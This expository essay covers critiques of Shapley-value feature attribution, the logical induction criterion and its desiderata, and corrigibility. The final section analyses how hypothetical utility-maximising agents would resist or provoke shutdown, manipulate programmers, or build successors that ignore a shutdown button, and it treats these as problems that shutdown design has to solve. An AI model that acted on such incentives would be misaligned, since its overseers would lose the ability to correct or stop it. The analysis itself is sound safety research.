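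Other critics doubt that the axioms suit explanations. Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason to expect importance to be additive when features interact. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. If three features have the values 10, 1 and 1, the output is 10, and each feature gets a Shapley value of 10/3. But raising the first feature by 1 changes the output to 11, while raising either of the others by 1 changes it to 20. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) says the four axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models, and offers an alternative that takes account of causes.

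### What the explanations cannot reveal

People often read a positive Shapley value as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, proved that this inference is unreliable. Here are two models that score applicants by income alone, with equal numbers of applicants in each of five income bands:

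| Income band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| Model B | 30 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

An applicant in band 3 scores 50 under both models, which is 10 above average. Income is the only feature, so its Shapley value is +10 in both cases. But moving up a band would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B. We could also make the Shapley value zero, or any other number, by changing only the scores in bands 1 and 5, leaving the scores near band 3 as they are.

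The theorem generalises this example. It covers every method that is complete (the contributions add up to the output minus the average) and linear (if a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets what it would get from its own function alone). Suppose someone uses such a method to decide which of two ways a model behaves near a particular case. Let specificity be their worst-case chance of being right when the first description is true, and sensitivity their worst-case chance when the second is true. Then

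specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

and tossing a coin already achieves 1. The proof requires some of the comparison cases to lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and the models to be flexible enough to change shape there. Ordinary neural networks are. Linear models aren't, and for them the usual methods work.

This is a worst-case result, so trained models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Simpler methods, such as measuring the model's slope at the given case, sometimes did better on tabular data but not on images. Misreading Shapley values can have serious consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took values near zero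 to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features, and finds that scoring groups of features together can avoid this problem. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) constructs classifiers in which features crucial to a prediction get a Shapley value of zero. It rejects the reply that Shapley values just measure a different kind of importance, because early advocates had said a value of zero would mean no influence.

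That reply still seems to me the best defence available, provided its supporters give up the promise.

Shapley values divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features, and none of the axioms cover what would happen if a feature changed.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has strengthened the mathematics of Shapley values but has not settled what they are useful for. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness directly for explanations of models, using restricted versions of symmetry and a consistency condition, and concludes that the axiomatic motivation is valid. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* likewise reports that researchers find the four original properties naturally desirable in a measure of importance. However, *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable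 Importance Measures* (2025) warns that Shapley values can give irrelevant variables some importance. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes provable bounds on the values for neural networks, but this still requires choosing a game first, which the paper calls a central question.

Shapley values are easiest to defend when someone has a total to divide. For example, *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) describes work that divides a model's false positive rate among its features. An applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help has a different question, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering it directly by running the model again with a higher income.

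## Replacing a list with one criterion, as logical induction does

Shapley needed only four axioms, but researchers who wanted to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims had many more requirements and didn't agree on which ones mattered. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) collected seventeen desiderata and wrote that it wasn't clear what would count as a satisfactory solution. They then designed an algorithm to meet two of the seventeen and proved that ten others follow.

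### Uncertainty about what follows from what

We can be unsure what a computer program will print for two reasons. The output may depend on a coin toss we didn't see, or we may know exactly how the program works but not have had time to work out the result. The second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty, and we can reduce it just by thinking.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any statement implies a mathematical truth, and we have to be at least as sure of the digit as we are that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the claim that it is leads to a contradiction, so its probability has to be 0. Either way, probability theory forbids an answer of 10 percent, even from someone who can't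 calculate the digit. More generally, as Yuan (2016) explains in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, probabilities that obey these laws and give the axioms probability 1 must also give every theorem probability 1.

Mathematicians often hold beliefs that fall between certainly true and certainly false. In Yuan's example, a large number N that nobody has tested has roughly a 1 in ln N chance of being prime. For a number near 10¹⁰⁰, that is about 1 in 230, even though the number either is prime or isn't.

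The betting argument for the laws of probability makes the problem worse. By this argument, anyone who would accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, is irrational. Suppose we pay 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the digit is a 7. If the bookie has already calculated that it's a 3, our loss was certain from the start. As the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, a bookie can guarantee our loss by knowing just one logical fact that we don't, so the argument implies that everyone who isn't logically omniscient is irrational. He and Ian Hacking called for a weaker version.

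### The seventeen desiderata

The list mixes very different concerns. Here it is in groups, with the original numbers:

| Concern | Desideratum | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1. Computable approximability | A computer can calculate the probabilities and keep refining them |
| | 14. Efficiency | The calculation is fast enough to use |
| | 15. Decision rationality | The method can concentrate on the claims that matter for a decision |
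| Consistency | 2. Coherence in the limit | The probabilities approach values that obey all the laws of logic and probability |
| | 3. Approximate coherence | Related claims have roughly consistent probabilities before anyone settles them |
| | 9. Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities roughly obey Bayes' theorem |
| | 12. Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book in practice |
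| Learning | 4. Statistical patterns | With nothing better to go on, a claim's probability matches how often similar claims are true |
| | 5. Calibration | About 80 percent of the claims with a probability of 80 percent are true |
| | 8. Universal inductivity | Given unlimited time, the method predicts as well as an ideal predictor, within a constant factor |
| | 13. Gaifman inductivity | As we see all the instances of a "for every x" claim, its probability approaches 1 |
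| | 17. Use of old evidence | Facts we already knew can support a new theory |
| Open-mindedness | 6. Non-dogmatism | Only a proof or a disproof justifies a probability of 1 or 0 |
| | 7. Uniform non-dogmatism | A consistent theory can have infinitely many axioms and still get a positive probability, if a computer can list them |
| Self-knowledge | 10. Introspection | The method is right about its own current probabilities |
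| | 11. Self-trust | It treats its future probabilities as more accurate than its present ones |
| Impossible cases | 16. Counterpossible questions | It gives sensible answers about what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true |

The ideal predictor in the eighth desideratum is Ray Solomonoff's, which no computer can run. It gives weight to every pattern that a program could generate, with more weight on simpler ones.

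Approximate coherence, the third desideratum, is easy to confuse with coherence in the limit. Suppose we know that a slow program will print either 0 or 1, but not both. A method could give each answer a probability of 100 percent until the program finishes, then correct itself, and still be coherent in the limit. Approximate coherence requires the method to assign probabilities that don't add up to more than 100 percent much sooner.

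### Why the whole list is impossible

The first two desiderata are compatible, though only just. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computer can calculate coherent probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic, but that a computer can produce estimates that approach such probabilities in the limit. Adding the thirteenth desideratum, which Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964, makes even this impossible. The proof is simplest if we apply his condition to claims of any complexity:

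1. Take a claim that a calculation can settle, such as "97 is prime". The axioms prove it or refute it, so coherence gives it probability 1 if it's true and 0 if it's false.
2. Now take the claim that every number has some property we can check in this way. If the claim is true, any finite batch of instances has probability 1, so by Gaifman's condition the general claim does too. If it's false, some instance has probability 0, and the general claim can't be more probable than an instance it implies.
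3. The same reasoning works for claims with more layers, such as "for every x there is a y". Every sentence of arithmetic therefore ends up with probability 1 if it's true and 0 if it's false.
4. If a computer could approximate these probabilities, we could write a formula of arithmetic that means "has a limiting probability of 1". That formula would define truth for arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

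The thirteenth desideratum covers only the claims in step 2, but Garrabrant and his colleagues report that the conflict remains.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski had found a stronger conflict in 2013. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New report* (2014), if the probability of every true claim of the step 2 kind approaches 1, and some modest coherence properties hold, then some short true claims of the form "for every x there is a y" have limiting probabilities arbitrarily close to 0.

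A relative of the liar sentence shows how this can happen. Let λ be the sentence "from some day on, λ's probability stays below 99 percent". Suppose λ is true. Then there is a day N such that λ's probability is below 99 percent on day N and every day after it. We can check each of those days, so by Gaifman's condition the probability of this claim about N approaches 1. But the claim implies λ, so λ's probability also approaches 1 and must eventually pass 99 percent, which contradicts the supposition.

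So λ is false, which means its probability is at least 99 percent on infinitely many days. If the probability has a limit, that limit is at least 99 percent, and the limiting probability of the true claim "not λ" is at most 1 percent. We can build similar false sentences with 99.9 percent, 99.99 percent and so on. The claim that they are all false can't be more probable than any of its parts, so its limiting probability is 0. Non-dogmatism forbids that, because the claim is true and sound axioms can't refute it. The first, sixth and thirteenth desiderata therefore conflict even with a very weak form of the second.

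### The criterion

Garrabrant and his colleagues kept the betting argument but limited what the bookie can compute, which weakens the condition the argument supports. Their definition has four parts.

- **Prices:** on each day n, an algorithm sets a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1 for every sentence φ. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it's false, and the algorithm has to buy or sell at its own price. We read the price as a probability.
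- **A slow deductive process:** this is a growing list of proved sentences, with Dₙ standing for the list on day n. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
- **Traders:** a trader is a program that, each day, outputs a rule for how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell at which prices. It must do this in time polynomial in n, and the amounts must vary continuously with the prices, without sudden jumps.
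- **Plausible worlds:** a world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if the labels respect "and", "or" and "not" and everything in Dₙ comes out true. It may contain deeper contradictions that the process hasn't exposed yet.

Write W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for a trader's net worth after n days of trading, counting cash and valuing the shares as they would be worth in world W. The trader exploits the prices if the set

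{W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day and W is plausible on day n}

is bounded below but not bounded above. In words, there is a limit to how much the trader could plausibly have lost, but no limit to how much it could plausibly have gained. Prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit satisfy the logical induction criterion, and an algorithm that produces them is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The proof arrives on day 10. On day 9, the sentence is still false in some plausible world, and in that world the trader is down $4.50. On day 10, the trader's ten shares are worth $10 in every plausible world, so the trader is up $5 and gains another 50 cents every day after that. The trader's net worth never falls below −$4.50 and grows without limit, so the trader exploits these prices.

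A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever settles. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but can't prove either φ or ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, in every plausible world at least one set of shares pays $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead.

The lower bound keeps reckless bets from counting as skill. Someone who buys a share of an undecidable claim every day at 50 cents ends up very rich in some plausible worlds and deeply in debt in others. They have taken a large gamble without finding a mistake in the prices.

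### Betting on the digits of π

Of the digits of π computed so far, about one in ten is a 7. Let the claim for day n be "the 2ⁿth digit of π is a 7", which is quick to write down and, as far as we know, slow to check. The nth digit wouldn't work, because a program can calculate it in polynomial time and wouldn't need statistics. Now suppose an algorithm prices these claims too low, at 9 cents or less, and a trader buys a share every day.

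If the deductive process settled each claim overnight, the trader would exploit the prices. Ten thousand shares would cost at most $900 and about a thousand would pay $1 each, for a profit of around $100. Early bad luck might put the trader in debt for a while. But if the frequency of 7s tends to 10 percent, the average gain tends to at least a cent a share, so the trader's debt stays bounded while its profit grows without limit.

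This fails when claims settle late. Suppose the process settles the claim for day n on day 2ⁿ. By day 1,000 it has settled nine claims, and the trader holds 991 open shares that may have cost $89.19. In some plausible world, all of them are worthless. By day 1,000,000 the open shares may have cost nearly $90,000. The trader's plausible losses have no limit, so by the definition it isn't exploiting the prices, even though it's right about the digits.

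A trader can fix this by never holding more than one open share, so that it never has more than 9 cents invested at once. It buys on day 1 and waits for settlement on day 2, then buys again and waits until day 4, then day 16, then day 65,536. The next settlement comes on day 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits. A logical inductor can't keep the prices low for ever, because the trader's profit would then grow without limit, but it could keep them low for a very long time.

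The patient trader buys only some of the shares, so it also needs 7s to turn up 10 percent of the time among the digits it bets on. Garrabrant and his colleagues therefore assume that the digits are pseudorandom, meaning that no selection rule available to a trader picks out digits among which 7s have a different frequency. On that assumption, they prove that the price on the day of asking approaches 10 cents. In the general version of the theorem, a trader may spread a limited stake over many claims while it waits, which is less risky than betting it all on one digit. The price of each share still eventually goes to $0 or $1, after the deductive process has settled the claim.

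### How to build a logical inductor

With one trader and one sentence, we can set a price at which the trader does nothing. If it buys 10 × (0.6 − p) shares when the price is p dollars, that price is 60 cents. The sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" shows why the trader's orders must change continuously with the price. At 40 cents the sentence is true and a share is worth $1, while at 60 cents it's false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price, but one that has to change gradually must pass through a price at which it doesn't trade.

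Extending the same idea to many sentences requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Suppose a procedure raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the trader's rule is continuous, the theorem guarantees a set of prices that the procedure leaves unchanged. At those prices, for each sentence, the trader either does nothing, buys at $1 or sells at $0, none of which can make money. A computer can only approximate these prices, but it can shrink the error each day so that the total effect stays small.

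That defeats one trader, and a logical inductor has to withstand all of them. Garrabrant and his colleagues merge them into a single trader:

1. List every polynomial-time trader, and bring the kth one in on day k, so that only finitely many are active on any day.
2. For each trader, and for each budget of b dollars (b = 1, 2, 3 and so on), make a copy that behaves like the original but cuts back any trade that could plausibly put it more than b dollars in debt.
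3. Add all the copies together, scaling down the copy of trader k with budget b by a factor of 2^(k+b). The most that they can all lose together is the sum of b/2^(k+b) over every k and b, which is $2.
4. Each day, set prices at which the merged trader can't profit, apart from the small errors.

Suppose some trader did exploit these prices. Its plausible losses have a limit, so one of its copies has a budget large enough that it never has to cut back a trade. That copy's gains have no limit, even after they are scaled down by a fixed factor. The other copies can lose at most $2 in total, so they can't cancel these gains. The merged trader's gains would then have no limit either, which step 4 rules out. Without the budgets, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's gains.

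The merged trader takes longer than polynomial time to run. That doesn't matter for the proof, because the algorithm that sets the prices only has to be computable.

### Ten desiderata from one

The construction is designed to satisfy only two items on the list, computability (1) and inexploitability (12). Items 2 to 11 follow because, if any of them failed, some trader could profit forever, and most of the proofs describe that trader.

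If a price kept swinging between 60 and 70 cents, a trader could buy at the bottom and sell at the top, earning 10 cents each time. The criterion rules out such unlimited profit, so every price settles down. If a theorem's price settled at 95 cents, a trader could buy a share every day after the proof appeared and gain 5 cents on each. So the price of every theorem approaches $1, and similar arguments establish the other laws of probability in the limit.

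The prices also become consistent with each other before the answers are known. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, and on day n the algorithm charges 40 cents for a share in each of the three possible outputs on input n. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and later pay out exactly $1, whichever output is printed. If this kept happening, the trader would exploit the prices, so the sum of the three prices must approach $1, however long the program takes to run.

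Similar reasoning leads to what Garrabrant and colleagues regard as the method's main appeal. If a program can quickly write down a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, possibly long before that theorem is proved. This holds even if the proofs get longer and longer. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

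For non-dogmatism, the trader starts with a dollar. It buys one share of a claim when the price falls to 50 cents, another share of the same claim when the price falls to 25 cents, and so on. If the price kept falling toward zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares without ever spending more than its dollar. If the claim can't be refuted, all those shares pay in some plausible world. So the criterion prevents the price of an irrefutable claim from approaching zero.

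Logical induction avoids the liar paradox despite this self-knowledge. Let Lₙ be the sentence "the price of Lₙ on day n is at most 30 cents". Traders would buy Lₙ if its price were clearly below 30 cents, since it would be true, and sell it if its price were clearly above, since it would be false. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of Lₙ on day n approaches 30 cents as n grows. Traders can't profit there because they can't react to arbitrarily small differences in price. Self-trust also holds approximately: if we assume that a sentence's price tomorrow will be at least 80 cents, its price today under that assumption should be about 80 cents or more.

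Conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a new axiom also gives the prices of a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. This holds even though prices on individual days can be inconsistent. On day 17, for example, the price of "φ and ψ" might be 12 cents while the price of ψ alone is 1 cent. The probability of φ given ψ would then be 1,200 percent if the definition didn't cap it at 100.

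Five desiderata remain. The thirteenth can't be satisfied together with the others, and the consistency of arithmetic shows what giving it up means. On day n, the price of the claim that no proof of n symbols or fewer leads to a contradiction approaches $1 as n grows. But if arithmetic is consistent, its axioms can't prove that it is, so by non-dogmatism the price of the general claim that arithmetic is consistent settles somewhere below $1. This seems acceptable, since the axioms leave the question open. The algorithm also fails the two desiderata about using resources well (14 and 15), and its performance on counterpossible questions and old evidence (16 and 17) is unclear.

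It's impressive that ten requirements, which different people had proposed for different reasons over several decades, follow from a single one. Garrabrant and his colleagues take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning about logic is, much as the original Dutch book argument supports ordinary probability theory. But the criterion implies a formal version of each desideratum, which is sometimes weaker than the wording suggests. For example, non-dogmatism is the requirement that a good reasoner shouldn't be certain of anything without proof. A logical inductor can still be certain without proof on any particular day, because the formal requirement applies only to its limiting prices.

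### What the criterion leaves open

Everything the criterion implies has that weakness. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, it is still a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from one bad day. The same is true if we do this for the first trillion days. So on any given day, the criterion allows a logical inductor to give any probability to the conjecture that P ≠ NP. It requires only that the price approach $1 if there's a proof, $0 if there's a disproof, and something in between if there's neither.

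The theorems about early learning have the same limitation. They guarantee that, for any chosen margin, there is some day N after which the price of the nth claim on day n is within that margin of the right value, but they don't specify N. Garrabrant and his colleagues describe their algorithm's convergence bounds as poor and call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

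Mercier and colleagues, who don't discuss logical induction, object to guarantees of this kind. Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows. If we can only approach a probability in the limit, without knowing how far off we are at any stage, it might as well be undefinable for practical purposes. Logical induction partly meets this objection, because a logical inductor's prices on any day are computable and efficient traders can't keep beating them. But this doesn't guarantee how accurate the prices will be by a fixed deadline.

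The algorithm also has no way to choose which questions to investigate. It uses whatever the deductive process proves next, and nobody can direct it to look for evidence about one conjecture. In the discussion below Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield complained that this leaves out one of the most interesting parts of the subject, how mathematicians come to have reasonable hunches. They rely heavily on analogies between fields. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the algorithm's inventors, replied that a logical inductor does pick up some analogies. If a program can quickly write down two series of hard claims, and the nth claims in each are usually true or false together, the prices will come to reflect that. The category theorist Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies can be paired up so neatly. Benson-Tilsen's broader answer was that if mathematicians' hunches follow any procedure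 that runs in polynomial time, some trader uses that procedure, and the prices have to become at least as accurate as its predictions. That is true, but it doesn't help us find out what the procedure is.

Corfield also gave an example that helps with the seventeenth desideratum. Astronomers counted the known shift in Mercury's orbit as strong evidence for Einstein's theory, although on a simple reading of Bayes' theorem it shouldn't have counted, because they were already certain of it. In Corfield's example, someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50 percent sure that it's right. A friend points out that if the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. If there was a 10 percent chance that the formula was wrong but would pass this test anyway, the person's confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about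 83 percent. The person already knew the area of a ring, but learned that the formula implies it. That is a logical fact, so a theory of logical uncertainty can at least represent this kind of evidence.

The definition also has a loophole, because it refers to one particular deductive process. Suppose a process will announce that the sentences c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on are true, one after another. A designer who knows this can price them all at $1 from the beginning. No trader will ever profit from those prices, but the algorithm hasn't learned anything, and it would have lost money for ever if the process had announced the opposite. We can close the loophole by requiring a single method that reads the announcements as they arrive and satisfies the criterion for every possible deductive process. The merged-trader algorithm already meets this stronger requirement, because its construction works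 for any deductive process. The stronger requirement also comes closer to what "induction" means, but it still allows the trillion bad days.

### From beliefs to decisions

Using a logical inductor's probabilities to choose the option with the highest expected payoff fails, as Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. The agent would need to know what it would have received from the options it turned down, and it never finds out. Choosing at random now and then would solve the problem, but they don't think rationality should require it.

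They also give an example in which perfect logical knowledge doesn't help. An agent can take 50 cents, or it can take a box that contains $1 if the agent's program chooses the 50 cents and is empty otherwise. Suppose the agent knows everything that follows from its program, including its choice. If it knows that it will take the 50 cents, it knows that the box contains $1, so it should take the box. If it knows that it will take the box, it knows that the box is empty, so it should take the 50 cents. An agent that knows its choice therefore can't pick the better option.

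Their replacement criterion is about an agent that faces one decision after another. Each time, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. Rival programs, which they call hypotheses, recommend options and promise rewards of their own. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested its advice, and the rewards in those tests must have fallen short of the promises by an ever-growing total.

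Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a sure 40 cents or a dollar multiplied by the 2ᵗth binary digit of π. One hypothesis is "take the digit and expect 49 cents". If the digits are unpredictable, taking them earns 50 cents on average, which is more than the hypothesis predicts, so the agent can't go on rejecting it. The agent's estimate therefore has to rise to at least 49 cents. By the first condition, the agent also has to earn that much, which it can do only by taking the digit almost every time. If the sure payment is 60 cents, the hypothesis "take the sure payment and expect 60 cents" is always right, so the agent has to learn to take the payment. In the problem with the box, the hypothesis "take the 50 cents and expect 50 cents" is just as reliable, so the agent ends up taking the 50 cents nearly always.

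To show that the conditions can be satisfied, Oesterheld and colleagues construct an agent that holds an auction among hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The winner makes the decision, pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, whose total grows without limit over time, so that a bad start doesn't exclude any of them permanently. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and they prove that less would not be enough.

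This is progress on the connection between belief and action, but it shares the main weakness of logical induction. The agent learns to treat remote binary digits of π as even bets, but it may do badly before then. Oesterheld and his colleagues don't think a better theory would fix this, because they hold that no theory can determine what odds we should accept on a single famous conjecture. They also gave up coherence, since their conditions are about rewards and don't imply that the agent's beliefs fit together. They leave open whether some modification would restore it.

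Other researchers have moved away from learning by track record. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) points out that a logical inductor in effect gives more weight to methods that have done well so far. The paper instead looks for rules that turn a heuristic argument into an estimate, assuming that two quantities are independent unless there's an argument that they aren't. For example, a logical inductor could estimate that a number near 10¹⁰⁰ has a 1 in 230 chance of being prime because the rule behind that estimate had worked on similar numbers. A heuristic estimator would reach the same figure from an argument about how primes thin out, without needing any earlier cases.

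Nothing has clearly replaced the 2016 criterion. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still presents it as one answer to logical uncertainty. Mercier and colleagues, writing the same year, are still unsure how to define computable probabilities that learn logically. They suggest starting with a much more modest condition, that anyone who has learned A and that A implies B should be certain of B. Unlike the logical induction criterion, this condition would apply on every day.

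## Working with a list that nothing is known to meet, as with corrigibility

Garrabrant and his colleagues published their seventeen desiderata together with an algorithm that met most of them. Research on corrigibility, by contrast, started with only a list. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. They listed what this would require and reported that they knew of no design that met these requirements.

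Their concern is with agents that choose whichever action has the highest expected utility, according to some function U that scores outcomes. Suppose programmers write the wrong U and later try to replace it. Judged by the old U, the replacement leads to worse outcomes, so the agent has a reason to stop them, even if it has worked out that they meant something else. A corrigible agent would have to do at least four things:

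- tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers
- repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least report the fault
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Adding penalties for deception is not as easy a solution as it looks, because the agent would then have a reason to search for ways of misleading people that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

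Making the agent unsure of its goal doesn't solve the problem either. In the paper's example, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The agent starts drugging people. It is willing to learn which drugs work best, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off. This is because the mistake is in the instruction to maximise satisfaction, which the agent doesn't doubt.

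### Five conditions for a shutdown button

Words like "manipulate" are hard to make exact, so Soares and colleagues studied a smaller problem. An agent has a shutdown button. Its programmers have two utility functions: Uₙ for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and Uₛ, which rewards shutting down safely. They want to combine the two into a single function U that meets at least these conditions:

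1. **Obedience:** U gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. **No prevention:** U gives it no reason to stop people from pressing the button.
3. **No provocation:** U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. **Successors:** U gives it a reason to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. **Task:** otherwise, the agent maximises Uₙ.

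In their model, the agent first takes an action, a₁. It then makes an observation, o, which reveals whether someone has pressed the button, and takes a second action, a₂, which may be to shut down. The agent knows how likely each observation is after each possible first action, and it chooses both actions to maximise expected utility.

The simplest way to combine the functions is to use Uₙ if nobody presses the button and to give a fixed reward, c, for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent's task is worth 10 and there is a 50 percent chance that somebody will press the button. The agent can either talk the programmers out of pressing it or alarm them into pressing it, and the effort of doing either reduces the value of the task by 1.

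| First action | Chance of a press | Value of the task if nobody presses | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 10 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Prevent a press | 10% | 9 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Provoke a press | 90% | 9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

If c is below 7.75, the agent's best choice is to prevent a press, and if c is above 10.25, its best choice is to provoke one. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens in general. An action that otherwise lowers the agent's expected utility becomes worthwhile if it makes a press less likely and the reward is low enough, or if it makes a press more likely and the reward is high enough. The second case could be very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that people will press it.

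A reward of exactly 10 works in this example because the agent then expects the same amount whether or not anyone presses the button. But the less the agent loses by manipulation, the smaller the margin for error. If it loses 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range runs only from 9.775 to 10.025. No fixed reward stays right for long, because an agent whose prospects improve, perhaps because it wins a lottery, gains a reason to keep running, and one whose prospects get worse gains a reason to have itself shut down.

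### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a reward that adjusts itself, a method called utility indifference. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, U equals Uₙ if nobody presses the button, and Uₛ + f(a₁) if somebody does, where

f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | no press; a₁] − E[Uₛ | press; a₁].

If someone presses the button, the first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects to get from Uₛ. So for any first action, the agent expects the same utility with a press as without one, and it won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. In the example above, leaving the button alone is now worth 10 and both kinds of interference are worth 9. The correction doesn't depend on the second action, so once someone presses the button, the agent does whatever scores highest under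 Uₛ, which satisfies the obedience condition.

The same correction also makes the agent indifferent to whether its shutdown works. Suppose it is writing software to control machinery on a building site. Software that stops the machines on command takes slightly longer to write, which lowers the value of the project from 100 to 99.9. If someone presses the button and the machines keep going, Uₛ is −1,000,000.

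| | Machines stop on command | Machines ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| Uₙ if nobody presses | 99.9 | 100 |
| Uₛ if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction f | 99.9 | 1,000,100 |
| U if somebody presses | 99.9 | 100 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button, because the correction cancels the whole penalty. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent would do this no matter how small the saving or how large the penalty, so the successor condition fails entirely.

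The bans on prevention and provocation fail too, though less obviously. The correction depends on the expected value of Uₙ given that nobody presses the button, and the agent can raise that value by making sure the button is pressed after bad news. Suppose a coin is about to land, and Uₙ is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of Uₙ given no press is 10. After tails, the arm presses the button and the correction gives the agent 10. Building the arm raises the agent's expected utility from 5 to 10 without changing the odds of heads.

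A more powerful agent of this kind would take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down in all but the best outcomes. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button. And if it expected the programmers to shut it down after news it considered very good, it would have a reason to change the programmers.

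The coin problem may be fixable. Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent could reason about what would have happened without a press, instead of what it should expect given that there is no press. For example, the compensation after a press could be whatever the agent would have received in the same situation without the press. After tails that is 0, so building the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, and it is worth less than watching if building reduces the agent's payoff at all. Soares and colleagues left the details to later work.

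They thought the problem with the machinery would be harder to fix, because compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown is central to the method. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but it leads the agent to act as if it had false beliefs and to accept bad bets.

### The conflict between successors and the task

Part of the difficulty is that the listed conditions can conflict. Suppose the task condition requires the agent to act exactly like a Uₙ-maximiser until someone presses the button. A Uₙ-maximiser writes the quicker software because it gains 0.1 by doing so, but this violates the successor condition. On this reading, no utility function can satisfy both conditions when building obedient machines yields even slightly less Uₙ than building disobedient ones.

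Soares and colleagues describe this more cautiously as a tension between desiderata 4 and 5, because it isn't clear what "otherwise" should mean. They ask how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour. An agent that spends none builds machines that ignore the button, while one that spends as much as possible may use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. The programmers need either a ranking of the two desiderata or a rate at which the agent may trade one against the other, and the 2015 list includes neither.

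Defining Uₛ is difficult as well. An agent that is halfway through constructing a building can't safely stop the moment someone presses the shutdown button. But if it has to make the site safe first, parts of the agent may need to keep running for days.

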